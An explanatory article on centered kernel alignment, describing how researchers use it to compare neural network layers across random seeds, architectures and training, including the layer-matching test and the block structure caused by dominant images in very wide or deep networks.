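# What Centered Kernel Alignment Shows About Matching Layers Across Seeds, Architectures and Fine-Tuning

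## What CKA measures and how layers are compared with it

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two layers of artificial neural networks arrange the same set of inputs. Researchers use it to test whether two networks, or one network at two points in training, process images or text in similar ways internally. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because two networks can reach the same answers through different internal steps. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a tool for comparing networks, and later studies mostly follow its definition. The mathematics is older. The linear version equals the RV coefficient that Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and Cristianini and others (2002) and Cortes and others (2012) developed the general form for machine learning.

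### Why neurons cannot be paired off

A neural network transforms an input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. A random number called the seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training data, so two seeds give two independent training runs.

When the same network is trained from two seeds, comparing neuron 1 of layer 5 in one copy with neuron 1 of layer 5 in the other doesn't show whether the two layers are alike. One can shuffle a layer's neurons, and the next layer's weights to match, without changing what the network computes, so a neuron's position in its layer carries no meaning. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this lack of a natural correspondence as a key challenge in analysing hidden layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in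 *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, add that layers are very large and that an important feature may depend on several neurons at once, in which case any one-to-one pairing would miss it. Layers from different architectures may not even have the same number of neurons.

CKA avoids having to pair neurons between layers by comparing inputs within each layer. If a layer gives two photographs of dogs similar activations and a photograph of a truck very different ones, reordering its neurons does not change this. CKA therefore first measures how similar each layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how closely the two layers' sets of similarities agree.

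### The definition

The calculation starts with a fixed set of n inputs, called the probe data, which need not come from the networks' training data. One layer's activations in the first network on these inputs form a matrix X, the layer's representation, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The second layer's activations form a matrix Y with the same n rows and any number of columns.

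The next step is to center the activations by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the probe data. Adding the same vector to every input's activations therefore doesn't change the score, but shifting only some inputs' activations does, and critics of CKA have emphasized this.

From the centered matrix one forms the Gram matrix XXᵀ, the table of inner products between every pair of inputs. An inner product is large and positive when two inputs excite the same neurons in the same direction. Whatever the width of the two layers, their Gram matrices both have n rows and n columns, so one can multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Kornblith and colleagues point out that this sum equals ‖YᵀX‖²_F, which one gets by taking the inner product of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y, squaring each and adding. (The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm,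 the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.) Dividing by the size of the two Gram matrices gives linear CKA:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The score is 0 when no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other, and 1 when the two Gram matrices are proportional. Another version replaces the inner product with the RBF kernel, a function of the distance between inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found that both versions gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one, as most later researchers have.

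### What changes the score and what does not

A layer's CKA scores stay the same if we rotate or reflect its activations, reorder its neurons, or multiply all the activations by the same positive number. The scores do change if we stretch a single direction, for instance by tripling the output of one neuron.

CKA was deliberately designed to be sensitive to stretching some directions more than others. One objection is that the next layer can undo a stretch by shrinking the matching weights, which leaves the network's output the same. This is true of any invertible linear transformation, meaning any mixture of rotating and stretching that loses no information. By this argument, a good index should be unaffected by all of them, like canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a common earlier method. No index can be unaffected by both rotations and the stretching of single neurons without being unaffected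 by every invertible linear transformation, because each one breaks down into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation.

Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why a similarity index should ignore only rotations. One is a theorem. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an invertible matrix can turn any full-rank representation into any other, so an index that ignores invertible transformations must give all of them the same score. This problem arises in practice because some convolutional networks (image networks that slide small filters across the picture) have layers with more neurons than the training set has images.

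Their other reason is that the amount of variance along a direction matters to the network. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, progresses fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar high-variance directions. Rotating the activations, by contrast, leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged if the starting weights favour no direction.

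The theorem is no longer a strong argument once the probe examples comfortably outnumber the neurons. The choice then depends on the claim that large directions are the ones worth comparing. That claim is plausible but empirical, and Kornblith and colleagues allow that other weightings may suit some settings better.

### A worked example

In a small example, two layers receive the same four inputs. Layer A has two neurons, with the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the inputs sit at the corners of a square. Layer B has one neuron, with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1. It matches A's first neuron and carries no information about the second.

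All columns already average zero. B's neuron has an inner product of 4 with A's first neuron and 0 with its second, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. In the denominator, ‖XᵀX‖_F is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66, and ‖YᵀY‖_F is 4. CKA is therefore 16 / 22.6 = 0.71. Rotating the square by 45 degrees would leave CKA at 0.71, even though neither of A's neurons would then match B's.

Now triple one of A's neurons and leave everything else alone.

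| Layer A | Share of A's variance in its first neuron | CKA with layer B |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 50% | 0.71 |
| First neuron tripled | 90% | 0.99 |
| Second neuron tripled | 10% | 0.11 |

A carries the same information in all three rows. One can still tell from A which corner each input occupies, and a following layer could cancel the tripling by dividing its weights by three. Yet someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the layers are nearly identical in one row and almost unrelated in another.

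### The weighting by principal components

Another way of writing the formula shows where these numbers come from. The principal components of a representation are directions in activation space, ranked by how much of the variation between inputs each one carries. Let λᵢ be the amount of variance along the i-th component of X, and let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then, as Kornblith and colleagues show,

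CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

Each term measures how similarly one component of X and one component of Y order the inputs, weighted by the variance of both. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes the formula similarly, as a similarity between all pairs of components weighted by the variance they explain. CCA uses the same squared products without the weights, so a direction with a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the direction with the most.

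CKA weights high-variance components heavily. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives how perturbing a single component of a dataset changes the score. The effect on CKA depends on the square of that component's variance, whereas the effect on normalized Bures similarity, a related index, depends on the variance itself. A direction with ten times the variance of another therefore counts roughly a hundred times as much in CKA. Nguyen and colleagues note that when the first component of each layer holds nearly all the variance, CKA reduces to the squared alignment of those two components.

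A high CKA score is thus good evidence that two layers agree in their few largest directions, but weak evidence about their other directions. A low score can mean that the layers have little in common, or that one has a single strong direction that the other lacks.

### Reading a heatmap

Most studies compute CKA for every pair of layers and show the scores as a heatmap. Each axis lists the layers from input to output, and the colour of each cell gives the score for that pair.

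If both axes show the same network, the grid is symmetric and the diagonal is 1, since it compares each layer with itself. If the colour fades quickly away from the diagonal, the representation changes a good deal from layer to layer. Bright squares along the diagonal mark groups of layers that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, and one very large square means that a long run of layers have very high CKA with one another. A bright corner far from the diagonal means that early and late layers are similar.

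Many heatmaps also have a fine checkerboard texture, which comes from residual connections (or skip connections). These carry a layer's input around one or more processing steps and add it back to their result. Nguyen and colleagues explain that activations taken just after an addition resemble each other more than they resemble activations from inside the blocks. Whether the texture appears depends on which activations researchers include. Nguyen and colleagues include all intermediate representations, so their grids have far more rows than the network's official depth. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) also include normalization layers and the hidden activations inside blocks.

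When the axes show two different networks, no cell has to be 1, so a bright diagonal shows that layers at the same position resemble each other. If one network is deeper, the grid is a rectangle and the bright line runs from corner to corner, matching layers at the same proportion of total depth. A bright stripe across the whole grid is less informative because it marks a layer that resembles nearly every layer of the other network, so it doesn't identify a specific match. The layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues measures how often a layer in one network has its highest score with the layer at the same position in the other. Linear CKA did very well at this on small image networks, where CCA did badly.

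### Choices that each study makes

Two CKA scores from different papers are seldom directly comparable, because the formula leaves several decisions open.

**Probe data.** Nguyen and colleagues use the full test set of CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, even for networks trained on a fraction of the training images. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, use the development set of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English text. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report experiments in which inputs from a different distribution shifted CKA scores significantly, although model pairs that scored high on familiar data tended to score high on unfamiliar data too. They also describe how two networks can score high while relying on different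 features. Hair and eyes occur together in photographs of faces, so a network that relies on hair and one that relies on eyes can arrange the photographs alike.

Storing a large network's activations for a whole dataset takes a lot of memory, so Nguyen and colleagues average over batches of 256 inputs, using an estimator whose expected value does not depend on the batch size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the ordinary estimator gives inflated scores when there are few inputs. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) tests CKA variants with different kernels, estimators and scoring methods on ten pairs of synthetic datasets, and finds that they give different outputs on the same data.

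A convolutional layer produces activations at every position of an image, so its activation matrix can have either one long row per image, with all positions joined together, or a separate row for each position. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the long row discards the spatial layout, because CKA doesn't depend on the order of columns, while separate rows require both networks to have the same grid of positions or a rescaling to make the grids match.

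Language models raise the same issue with tokens, the words or pieces of words into which they split a text. Wu and colleagues use one row per word and take the activations at its last piece. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models in 91 pairs, uses only the last token of each input, so its scores concern how the models arrange whole problems. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses the tokens of one user query as rows, processes the query under two different sets of preliminary instructions, and averages the scores over 100 queries. This measures how tokens are arranged within a query, not how queries are arranged relative to one another. Inflated scores are also most likely when there are far fewer rows than neurons in a layer, as is usually the case with the tokens of a single query.

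When a network is fine-tuned, meaning that it is trained further on a narrower task, the natural comparison is between each layer and the same layer before fine-tuning. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does this for four models and plots the scores against relative depth because the models differ in their number of layers. For separately trained networks, one can compare layers at the same position or search for each layer's best match. The best match always scores at least as high as the layer at the same position, so a study that reports only best matches will make networks look more alike.

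### Four claims

Researchers have used CKA to support four broad claims about how networks organise what they learn.

1. **Seeds.** Networks that differ only in their seed come out alike layer by layer, and early layers agree more closely than late ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that as they widened their networks, the similarity of early layers levelled off sooner than that of later layers.

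2. **Architectures.** Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are organised unlike convolutional networks. Raghu and colleagues describe a nearly uniform representation from bottom to top in the former and distinct stages in the latter.

3. **Language models.** Related models match layer by layer. Wu and colleagues report greater similarity within a model family than between families, and the best agreement between layers at the same relative depth.

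4. **Fine-tuning.** Further training on a specific task mostly changes the late layers, a pattern that Wu and colleagues found in the language models of 2018 and 2019 and that *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* finds again in newer ones.

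## Retraining the same network from different random seeds

Retraining a network from different random seeds can show how much of its internal organisation is due to chance. Researchers keep the architecture, data and training procedure fixed, change only the seed, and compare the copies layer by layer. Any differences must then come from the seed. Researchers can also vary only the layer width or only the training set. Comparisons between finished models that different groups trained in different ways cannot isolate the effect of a single factor.

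### The earlier view

Before CKA, experiments of this kind mostly suggested that retrained networks share little in their middle layers.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier modelled on AlexNet, an influential 2012 network. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one copy, the researchers searched the same layer of another copy for the neuron with the most correlated activations. Some neurons had near-perfect matches, but for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. On average, neurons matched best in the first convolutional layer and worst in the fourth of five.

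Matching single neurons is a strict standard. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might represent human faces with six neurons and another with five, which would leave one neuron without a partner even though both networks represent the same thing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, therefore matched groups of neurons. Two groups match if every neuron in each is, within some tolerance, a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. The researchers trained five copies of each of several convolutional networks and measured what share of a layer's neurons belonged to the largest matching groups. The share was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks.

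Layers near the input and the output often scored higher. Wang and colleagues' explanation was that the first layers receive the same images through filters with few parameters, and the last layers have to agree because both networks give mostly correct answers. They left open whether the networks learn different things or their measure was poor. A short reply, *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019), used a simple example to show that two layers can have little or no subspace match even when their representations are mathematically equivalent.

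Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, applied CCA after discarding the directions with the least variance, keeping enough to explain 99% of it. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. They trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, some with the true labels and some with a fixed random shuffling of them. Early layers were equally similar in all groups. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were more similar to one another than those trained on shuffled labels, but they still differed considerably.

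Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks were more similar to one another, and that groups of more similar networks had higher test accuracy (the correlation between accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96). Researchers now associate the effect of width and the contrast between early and late layers with CKA, but both had already appeared in CCA results.

### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues suspected that the existing indexes were part of the problem, and proposed the layer-matching test as a minimum requirement for any index. They trained ten copies of a small ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. For each layer of each copy, they found the layer with the highest similarity score in every other copy and counted how often the two layers were at the same position. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the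 other nine would be right 11% of the time.

They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The Transformer is the architecture behind modern language models, and its encoder is the part that reads the source text. Each encoder had twelve sublayers, each with four points where activations can be recorded, so the right-hand column below gives a range.

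| Index | Correct layer, convolutional networks | Correct layer, Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel (medium bandwidth) | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| SVCCA (better of two variants) | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
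| Random guess | 11.1% | 8.3% |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA failed to find the matching layer in about six of 810 comparisons. PWCCA did no better than guessing, and mean CCA did much worse than guessing, which can only happen if it systematically scores the wrong layers higher. Dividing by the size of the two Gram matrices was essential, since the same formula without that step found the matching layer only 22.2% of the time.

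The Transformer results are much less one-sided. Every index did clearly better than chance, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. This is probably because all the sublayers of a Transformer have the same width and the 75,804 probe tokens far outnumbered the neurons. CCA scores depend heavily on how many neurons a layer has relative to the number of inputs, and the convolutional layers differ in size.

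CKA showed one pattern in the Transformers that did not show up in the other indexes. The sublayers alternate between attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward processing, which treats each word separately. At one recording point, just after a step that rescales each neuron, the CKA similarities formed a checkerboard, with sublayers of the same type resembling each other. CCA cannot detect this pattern because it ignores such rescaling.

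The 99.3% is therefore a result about one small convolutional architecture. It is strong evidence that layers at the same position correspond in that architecture, because no index could recover the order so reliably if the order weren't there. However, the test only checks which layer scores highest. A matching layer with a score of 0.4 passes if every other layer scores 0.3, so two networks can get a perfect result without being very similar.

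### Depth, width and training data

The matching result and the same paper's findings on width and on training data each come from a separate experiment, though they are easy to confuse.

Kornblith and colleagues varied the number of channels per layer and compared networks of equal width trained from different seeds. As the networks got wider, CKA between copies approached 1, and the similarity of early layers levelled off at smaller widths than that of later layers. Similarity therefore drops more with depth in narrow networks than in wide ones. This trend has limits, since very wide or deep networks can develop long blocks of near-identical layers that differ between seeds.

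Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with ten trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Layer by layer, the early layers were similar across the two groups, but the later ones were not. The result was much the same with either test set as probe data. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so training accounts for much of the agreement, although some similarity between early layers arises because they receive the same inputs.

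This experiment changes the data, so it doesn't measure how much late layers differ between seeds. Late layers may well be similar across seeds on one dataset and still differ between datasets, because the datasets have different classes to separate.

*Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) reports a similar contrast in YOLOv3, a network that locates objects in images. The paper compares a detector trained on real images with two trained on synthetic ones. For one real–synthetic pair, average CKA was 0.69 in the backbone, the layers that extract visual features, and 0.34 in the head, the layers that turn those features into detections. Repeating the experiment with a second seed gave 0.71 and 0.30. Every average in the paper changed by less than 0.04 between seeds, so the gap between backbone and head is far larger than the seed-to-seed variation,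 though two seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation.

But in those comparisons both detectors had the same seed, so they may have started from the same weights. In the paper's comparisons of detectors with different seeds, the early layers of the real-image and synthetic-image detectors no longer score close to 1, and the scores near the end of the network are higher. Part of the early agreement seems to have come from the shared starting point. Keeping the seed fixed in an experiment on training data can therefore exaggerate how much the early layers have learned in common.

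Similarity can also rise with depth. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trains models on one or more tasks, with three seeds each, and finds that CKA between single-task models rises in the later of the four layers it examines. Training on more tasks also increases the similarity between models. At layer 5, some pairs of single-task models scored as low as 0.48, while every pair trained on two tasks exceeded 0.84. Models trained on the same two tasks from different seeds scored at least 0.89, and agreement between seeds grew with the number of tasks.

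Morcos and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels fits the same explanation. True labels constrain what a network can usefully learn more than random labels do, and networks trained on true labels had more similar later layers. How tightly the training task constrains a layer may therefore matter more than the layer's depth. In ordinary image classifiers, early layers may agree because almost any visual task needs something like edge detectors, while the task constrains later layers less.

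### How much of a layer two seeds share

Since a high CKA score mainly reflects the directions with the most variance, Kornblith and colleagues also checked how many directions two copies of the network share. They tested each principal component of one network against the other network. Multiplying a component by its own network's Gram matrix stretches it without rotating it. If the second network arranges the inputs the same way along that component, multiplying by the second network's Gram matrix should stretch it by a similar amount and barely rotate it.

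Only the largest components passed. In every layer, the two networks shared far fewer directions than the activations had dimensions. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, they shared about ten directions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

In that last layer, the two networks may agree on little beyond the classes themselves, but another check by Kornblith and colleagues suggests that this is not true in general. In a somewhat larger convolutional network, they computed CKA separately for the images of each class, so that differences between classes could not contribute, and then averaged the results. The scores were similar to those for all images together, so the networks must also agree to some extent on how images within a class relate to each other.

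The small number of shared directions also explains much of the conflict with the earlier studies. CKA gives more weight to large directions than neuron matching and CCA do, so if most directions are small and differ between seeds, those two methods will give low similarity scores where CKA gives a high one.

Which result is more useful depends on whether the small directions matter. They seem to matter little for ordinary accuracy. In the SVCCA experiments, Raghu and colleagues reduced a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions that two differently seeded networks shared most strongly, and the network was nearly as accurate as before. Morcos and colleagues found that some directions settled early in training and remained stable, while others kept changing long after performance had levelled off. They concluded that the directions that kept changing were probably noise. Both results support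 CKA's emphasis on large directions, but they concern performance on familiar data. A direction that contributes nothing to that performance could still affect how a network handles unusual inputs.

Retraining experiments also can't show that two networks have learned the same features, even in the directions they share, because different features can produce similar arrangements of the inputs. Later experiments found high CKA scores between networks with visibly different first-layer filters. Model stitching, which joins the front of one network to the back of another, tests more directly whether two copies are interchangeable.

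### Language models with several seeds

Training a large language model ten times is expensive, so multi-seed studies use small models. Several of these studies also measure something other than the similarity of matching layers.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) trains Transformers on formal derivations before training them on ordinary text. To check whether its CKA results depend on the seed, it trains each model from three seeds on 10 billion tokens of text and computes CKA between all pairs of layers within each run. The resulting heatmaps hardly differ between seeds, which suggests that the models divide their processing into stages in the same way.

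Similar heatmaps are weaker evidence than a comparison of layers across runs, because each heatmap compares a network only with itself. If the second network represented every sentence exactly as the first network represented some other sentence, at every layer, the two heatmaps would be identical, yet CKA between the networks could be close to zero. The models that first learned from formal derivations also carry over most of their weights from that stage, so their runs may start closer together than those of networks trained from scratch.

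In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released a much larger collection, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Instead of CKA, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a model's representations. The probes' accuracy developed in much the same way across seeds, which suggests that the runs encoded this linguistic information to a similar degree. However, runs that differed only in seed still disagreed on many multiple-choice questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

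Van der Wal and colleagues also found two outliers among the ten runs of the largest model, both with sudden spikes in training loss. Researchers who train only two or three seeds could easily include such a run and have no way to recognise it as an outlier.

Rahamim and Belinkov (2023) repeated the layer-matching test most directly, in *ContraSim*. They compared five pairs of models from the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ in their starting weights. They also trained ten vision transformers on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

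| Models and probe data | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, Penn Treebank | 71.7% | 38.3% |
| MultiBERTs, Wikipedia text | 76.7% | 55.0% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 78.2% | 47.3% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 45.5% |

CKA again matches layers more accurately than PWCCA, this time on Transformers, but it still gets about a quarter of the matches wrong. Five pairs of twelve-layer models give only 60 comparisons, so the difference between the results on the two text collections is just three layers.

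When CKA matches a layer to the wrong one, the two are probably close in depth. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) also compares five pairs of BERT models with different seeds, and finds that CKA can distinguish layer 7 of one network from layers 4 and 10 of the other. By this measure, changing the seed alters a representation less than moving three layers up or down. With PWCCA, changing the seed could have a larger effect than even a large change in depth. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) adds that BERT's representations change gradually from layer to layer, which makes neighbouring layers easy to confuse. BERT's layers therefore match by position to within a few layers, which is less precise than in the small convolutional networks.

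Rahamim and Belinkov argue that a better index can match layers exactly. Their index is a small neural network trained on examples of matching and non-matching layers. It identified every layer correctly on new data from the collection it was trained on, and between 85% and 94% of layers on a different collection. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify a layer's position, and CKA misses some of it. But the index was trained to recognise positions, so its accuracy at that task doesn't make it a better measure of how similar two representations are.

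The drop in similarity with depth also appears in BERT. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* suggests, as a possible explanation, that shallow layers agree more across copies because they capture low-level features common to many texts, while deeper layers capture meanings that allow several plausible interpretations. The same idea, that deeper layers are less constrained, could explain the image results.

### Layers over the course of training

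In the SVCCA paper, Raghu and colleagues compared layers with themselves at different points in a single training run, using a convolutional and a residual network. Apart from the very top layers, layers closer to the input reached their final form earlier. They therefore froze the lower layers one after another during training, which saved computation and also seemed to improve accuracy on new data. Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time.

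CKA results depend on the architecture. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained a residual network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer for up to 4,000 passes through the data, long after the networks had fitted every training example. They compared each layer with itself at many pairs of points in training. When a layer changes little over a period, the heatmap shows a bright square. In many layers, these squares lined up with three phases of training, in which the network first learns general patterns, then memorises atypical or mislabelled examples, and then continues to change after it has fitted everything.

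In the vision transformer, all layers moved from one phase to the next at about the same time, but in the residual network they did not. Networks therefore don't always learn from the bottom up, and bottom-up learning can't by itself explain why early layers agree across seeds. The phases were also more distinct when the weights were updated with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

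Sharon and Dar found that in convolutional networks trained with Adam long after they fit the training data perfectly, the first layer was more similar to a random, untrained layer than to the same layer when the network performed best on new data. This conflicts with the usual view that early layers are stable. Two copies that stop training at different times could therefore receive a low score even in their first layer because of the difference in training length, regardless of the seed.

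## Blocks of near-identical layers in very wide and deep networks

Copies of a small image classifier trained from different seeds match layer by layer, but copies of a very large one often do not. Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep networks and found that the CKA heatmap of a large network often contains a big bright square, which represents a long run of consecutive layers that score as almost identical to one another. They called this pattern block structure. Layers in the block barely resemble the corresponding layers of a copy trained from another seed.

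The same researchers later traced the block pattern to a small number of input images. This undermines the conclusions that all the layers in a block do the same thing and that each training run arrives at its own version of it.

### Where blocks appear

Kornblith and colleagues reported an early sign of such blocks in the paper that introduced CKA for comparing networks. They made a small convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but going further reduced it. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. When simple classifiers were trained on each layer's activations, their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through that network. A 62-layer residual network (ResNet) did not show this pattern.

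Nguyen and colleagues varied size more systematically, training ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten seeds for each size. One series kept the standard width and ranged from 32 to 164 layers. Another had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the standard number of channels. The small networks' heatmaps showed only the checkerboard that skip connections produce. As the networks got deeper or wider, a block appeared, mostly in the last two of a ResNet's three stages. Its size and position varied with the seed. Wide networks without skip connections also developed blocks, so skip connections can't be the whole cause.

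Whether a block appears depends on the network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on fewer images, blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks. The task may also matter, since standard-width networks had to be deeper on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 before a block appeared.

A network with a block can still train well. The 164-layer network reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% for the 32-layer one. In the experiments of Kornblith and colleagues, by contrast, the deepest network had lost accuracy.

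A 38-layer ResNet of standard width has no block, and the heatmap comparing two seeds looks much like the heatmap of a single network. In the version ten times as wide, and in the 164-layer network, layers inside the block show very little similarity across seeds, though layers outside it still show some. Similarly, when a wide network is compared with a deep one, layers at the same relative depth match when neither has a block, but a layer inside a block has no good match in the other network.

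### How one component determines the score

In the layers of a block, the first principal component explains most of the variance. If λ₁ and μ₁ in the component-weighted formula for CKA are much larger than the other variances, only one term of the numerator matters, and the two square roots in the denominator shrink to λ₁ and μ₁:

CKA ≈ λ₁ μ₁ ⟨u₁, v₁⟩² / (λ₁ μ₁) = ⟨u₁, v₁⟩²

What remains is the squared cosine of the angle between u₁ and v₁, the lists of the inputs' positions along each layer's first component.

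The first component doesn't need to hold all the variance for this to happen, because the denominator squares the variances. Suppose two layers each have 21 components, with 80% of the variance in the first and 1% in each of the others. CKA is 0.997 if the layers share only the first component, and 0.003 if they share the other twenty but their first components are unrelated.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this in real networks. A heatmap of the squared cosines between first components looked much like the CKA heatmap, and the block nearly vanished when they removed the first component from every layer. In small networks, removing it changed almost nothing. They also found that the layers in a block still transformed their input nonlinearly, since the share of neurons with zero output was about the same inside and outside the block.

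### The images behind the first component

The direction differed from seed to seed, which was puzzling because a direction that persists through hundreds of recorded activations ought to reflect something important in the data. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, looked at where each test image falls along this direction.

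The positions formed two separate groups. Most images had small values, but a few, which the researchers called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In a given network, the same kind of image was dominant throughout the block, which explains why the block's layers share a first component. In networks without a block, the positions formed a single group, and the images with the largest values changed from layer to layer.

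The dominant images within a network look alike. In one 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they had blue backgrounds, and in a copy trained from another seed, they had white ones. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue, the shared feature could be a clear pink background or large dark spots.

To test whether background colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled whole images with the colour of a dominant image's top-left pixel. These solid-colour images produced even larger activations than the original photographs. The first network responded strongly to solid blue but not to solid white, and the second did the reverse. Solid green had little effect on either.

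This explains why scores between seeds are low. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images are dominant in one run and a different 100 are dominant in another. In each run, the dominant images all have the same high value on the first principal component, and all other images have the same low value. The squared cosine between the two first principal components is then about 0.0001. If those components hold nearly all the variance, CKA will be close to zero, however similarly the two networks arrange the remaining 9,800 images.

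### Removing the dominant images

The most direct evidence comes from changing the probe data but not the network. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the test images by their position along the first component of one layer in the block, dropped those with the largest values and recomputed the heatmap. Dropping the top 10% erased the block in all three 164-layer networks they examined, and dropping 1% was enough in one of them.

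Therefore, for at least nine images in ten, the layers of the block are not nearly identical. The network's weights did not change, so the same network can produce a heatmap with a block and one without. Sensitivity to a few inputs is a general property of CKA, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarises work showing that one can shift the score at will without changing what a network does.

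Switching to another kernel helps only partly. The linear kernel gives the strongest blocks because it multiplies the dominant images' large activations together. The cosine kernel doesn't depend on the size of the activations, but it still separates dominant images from ordinary ones because the dominant images' activations point in similar directions. Under the RBF kernel, which is based on distance, each dominant image is far from every other image, dominant or not. The three kernels therefore gave different heatmaps for the large networks, though not for a small one. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant images, the blocks disappeared under every kernel and the heatmaps looked alike.

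No fixed percentage of images to remove will suit every comparison. In one sample of 128 images, 14 were dominant for a wide network and only 2 for a deep one. The heatmaps also depend on the probe data. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 kept their blocks on CIFAR-100 images and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but their heatmaps looked very different on tissue images.

### Blocks during training

Blocks form very early in training. In a 110-layer ResNet, the first principal component held most of the variance after about 30 weight updates, and the heatmap changed little after the first 20 of 300 passes through the data. But the dominant images kept changing long afterwards, so layers inside the block partway through training could score low against the same layers of the finished network, even though both heatmaps showed the same square. A stable heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a network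 has settled on its final representation.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for ways to train large networks without blocks. Their own method adds a penalty whenever a layer's first principal component explains more than 20% of the variance. It eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy.

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6% of images | 56 layers, standard width | 77.8% | 79.2% |
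| CIFAR-10, 6% of images | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers, standard width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers, standard width | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.5% | 81.1% |

Large networks evidently don't need a dominant component to classify well. It is less clear that the component does harm, since penalizing it barely improves accuracy on the full CIFAR-10, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the penalty may affect accuracy in ways unrelated to the block.

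Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly varies how a network combines its parallel branches during training, eliminated the blocks at every size tested. Transfer learning, which starts from weights already trained on other data, made them fainter, as did training with batches of 16 images instead of 128. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks, as one would expect if background colour causes them.

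### Whether the layers in a block are redundant

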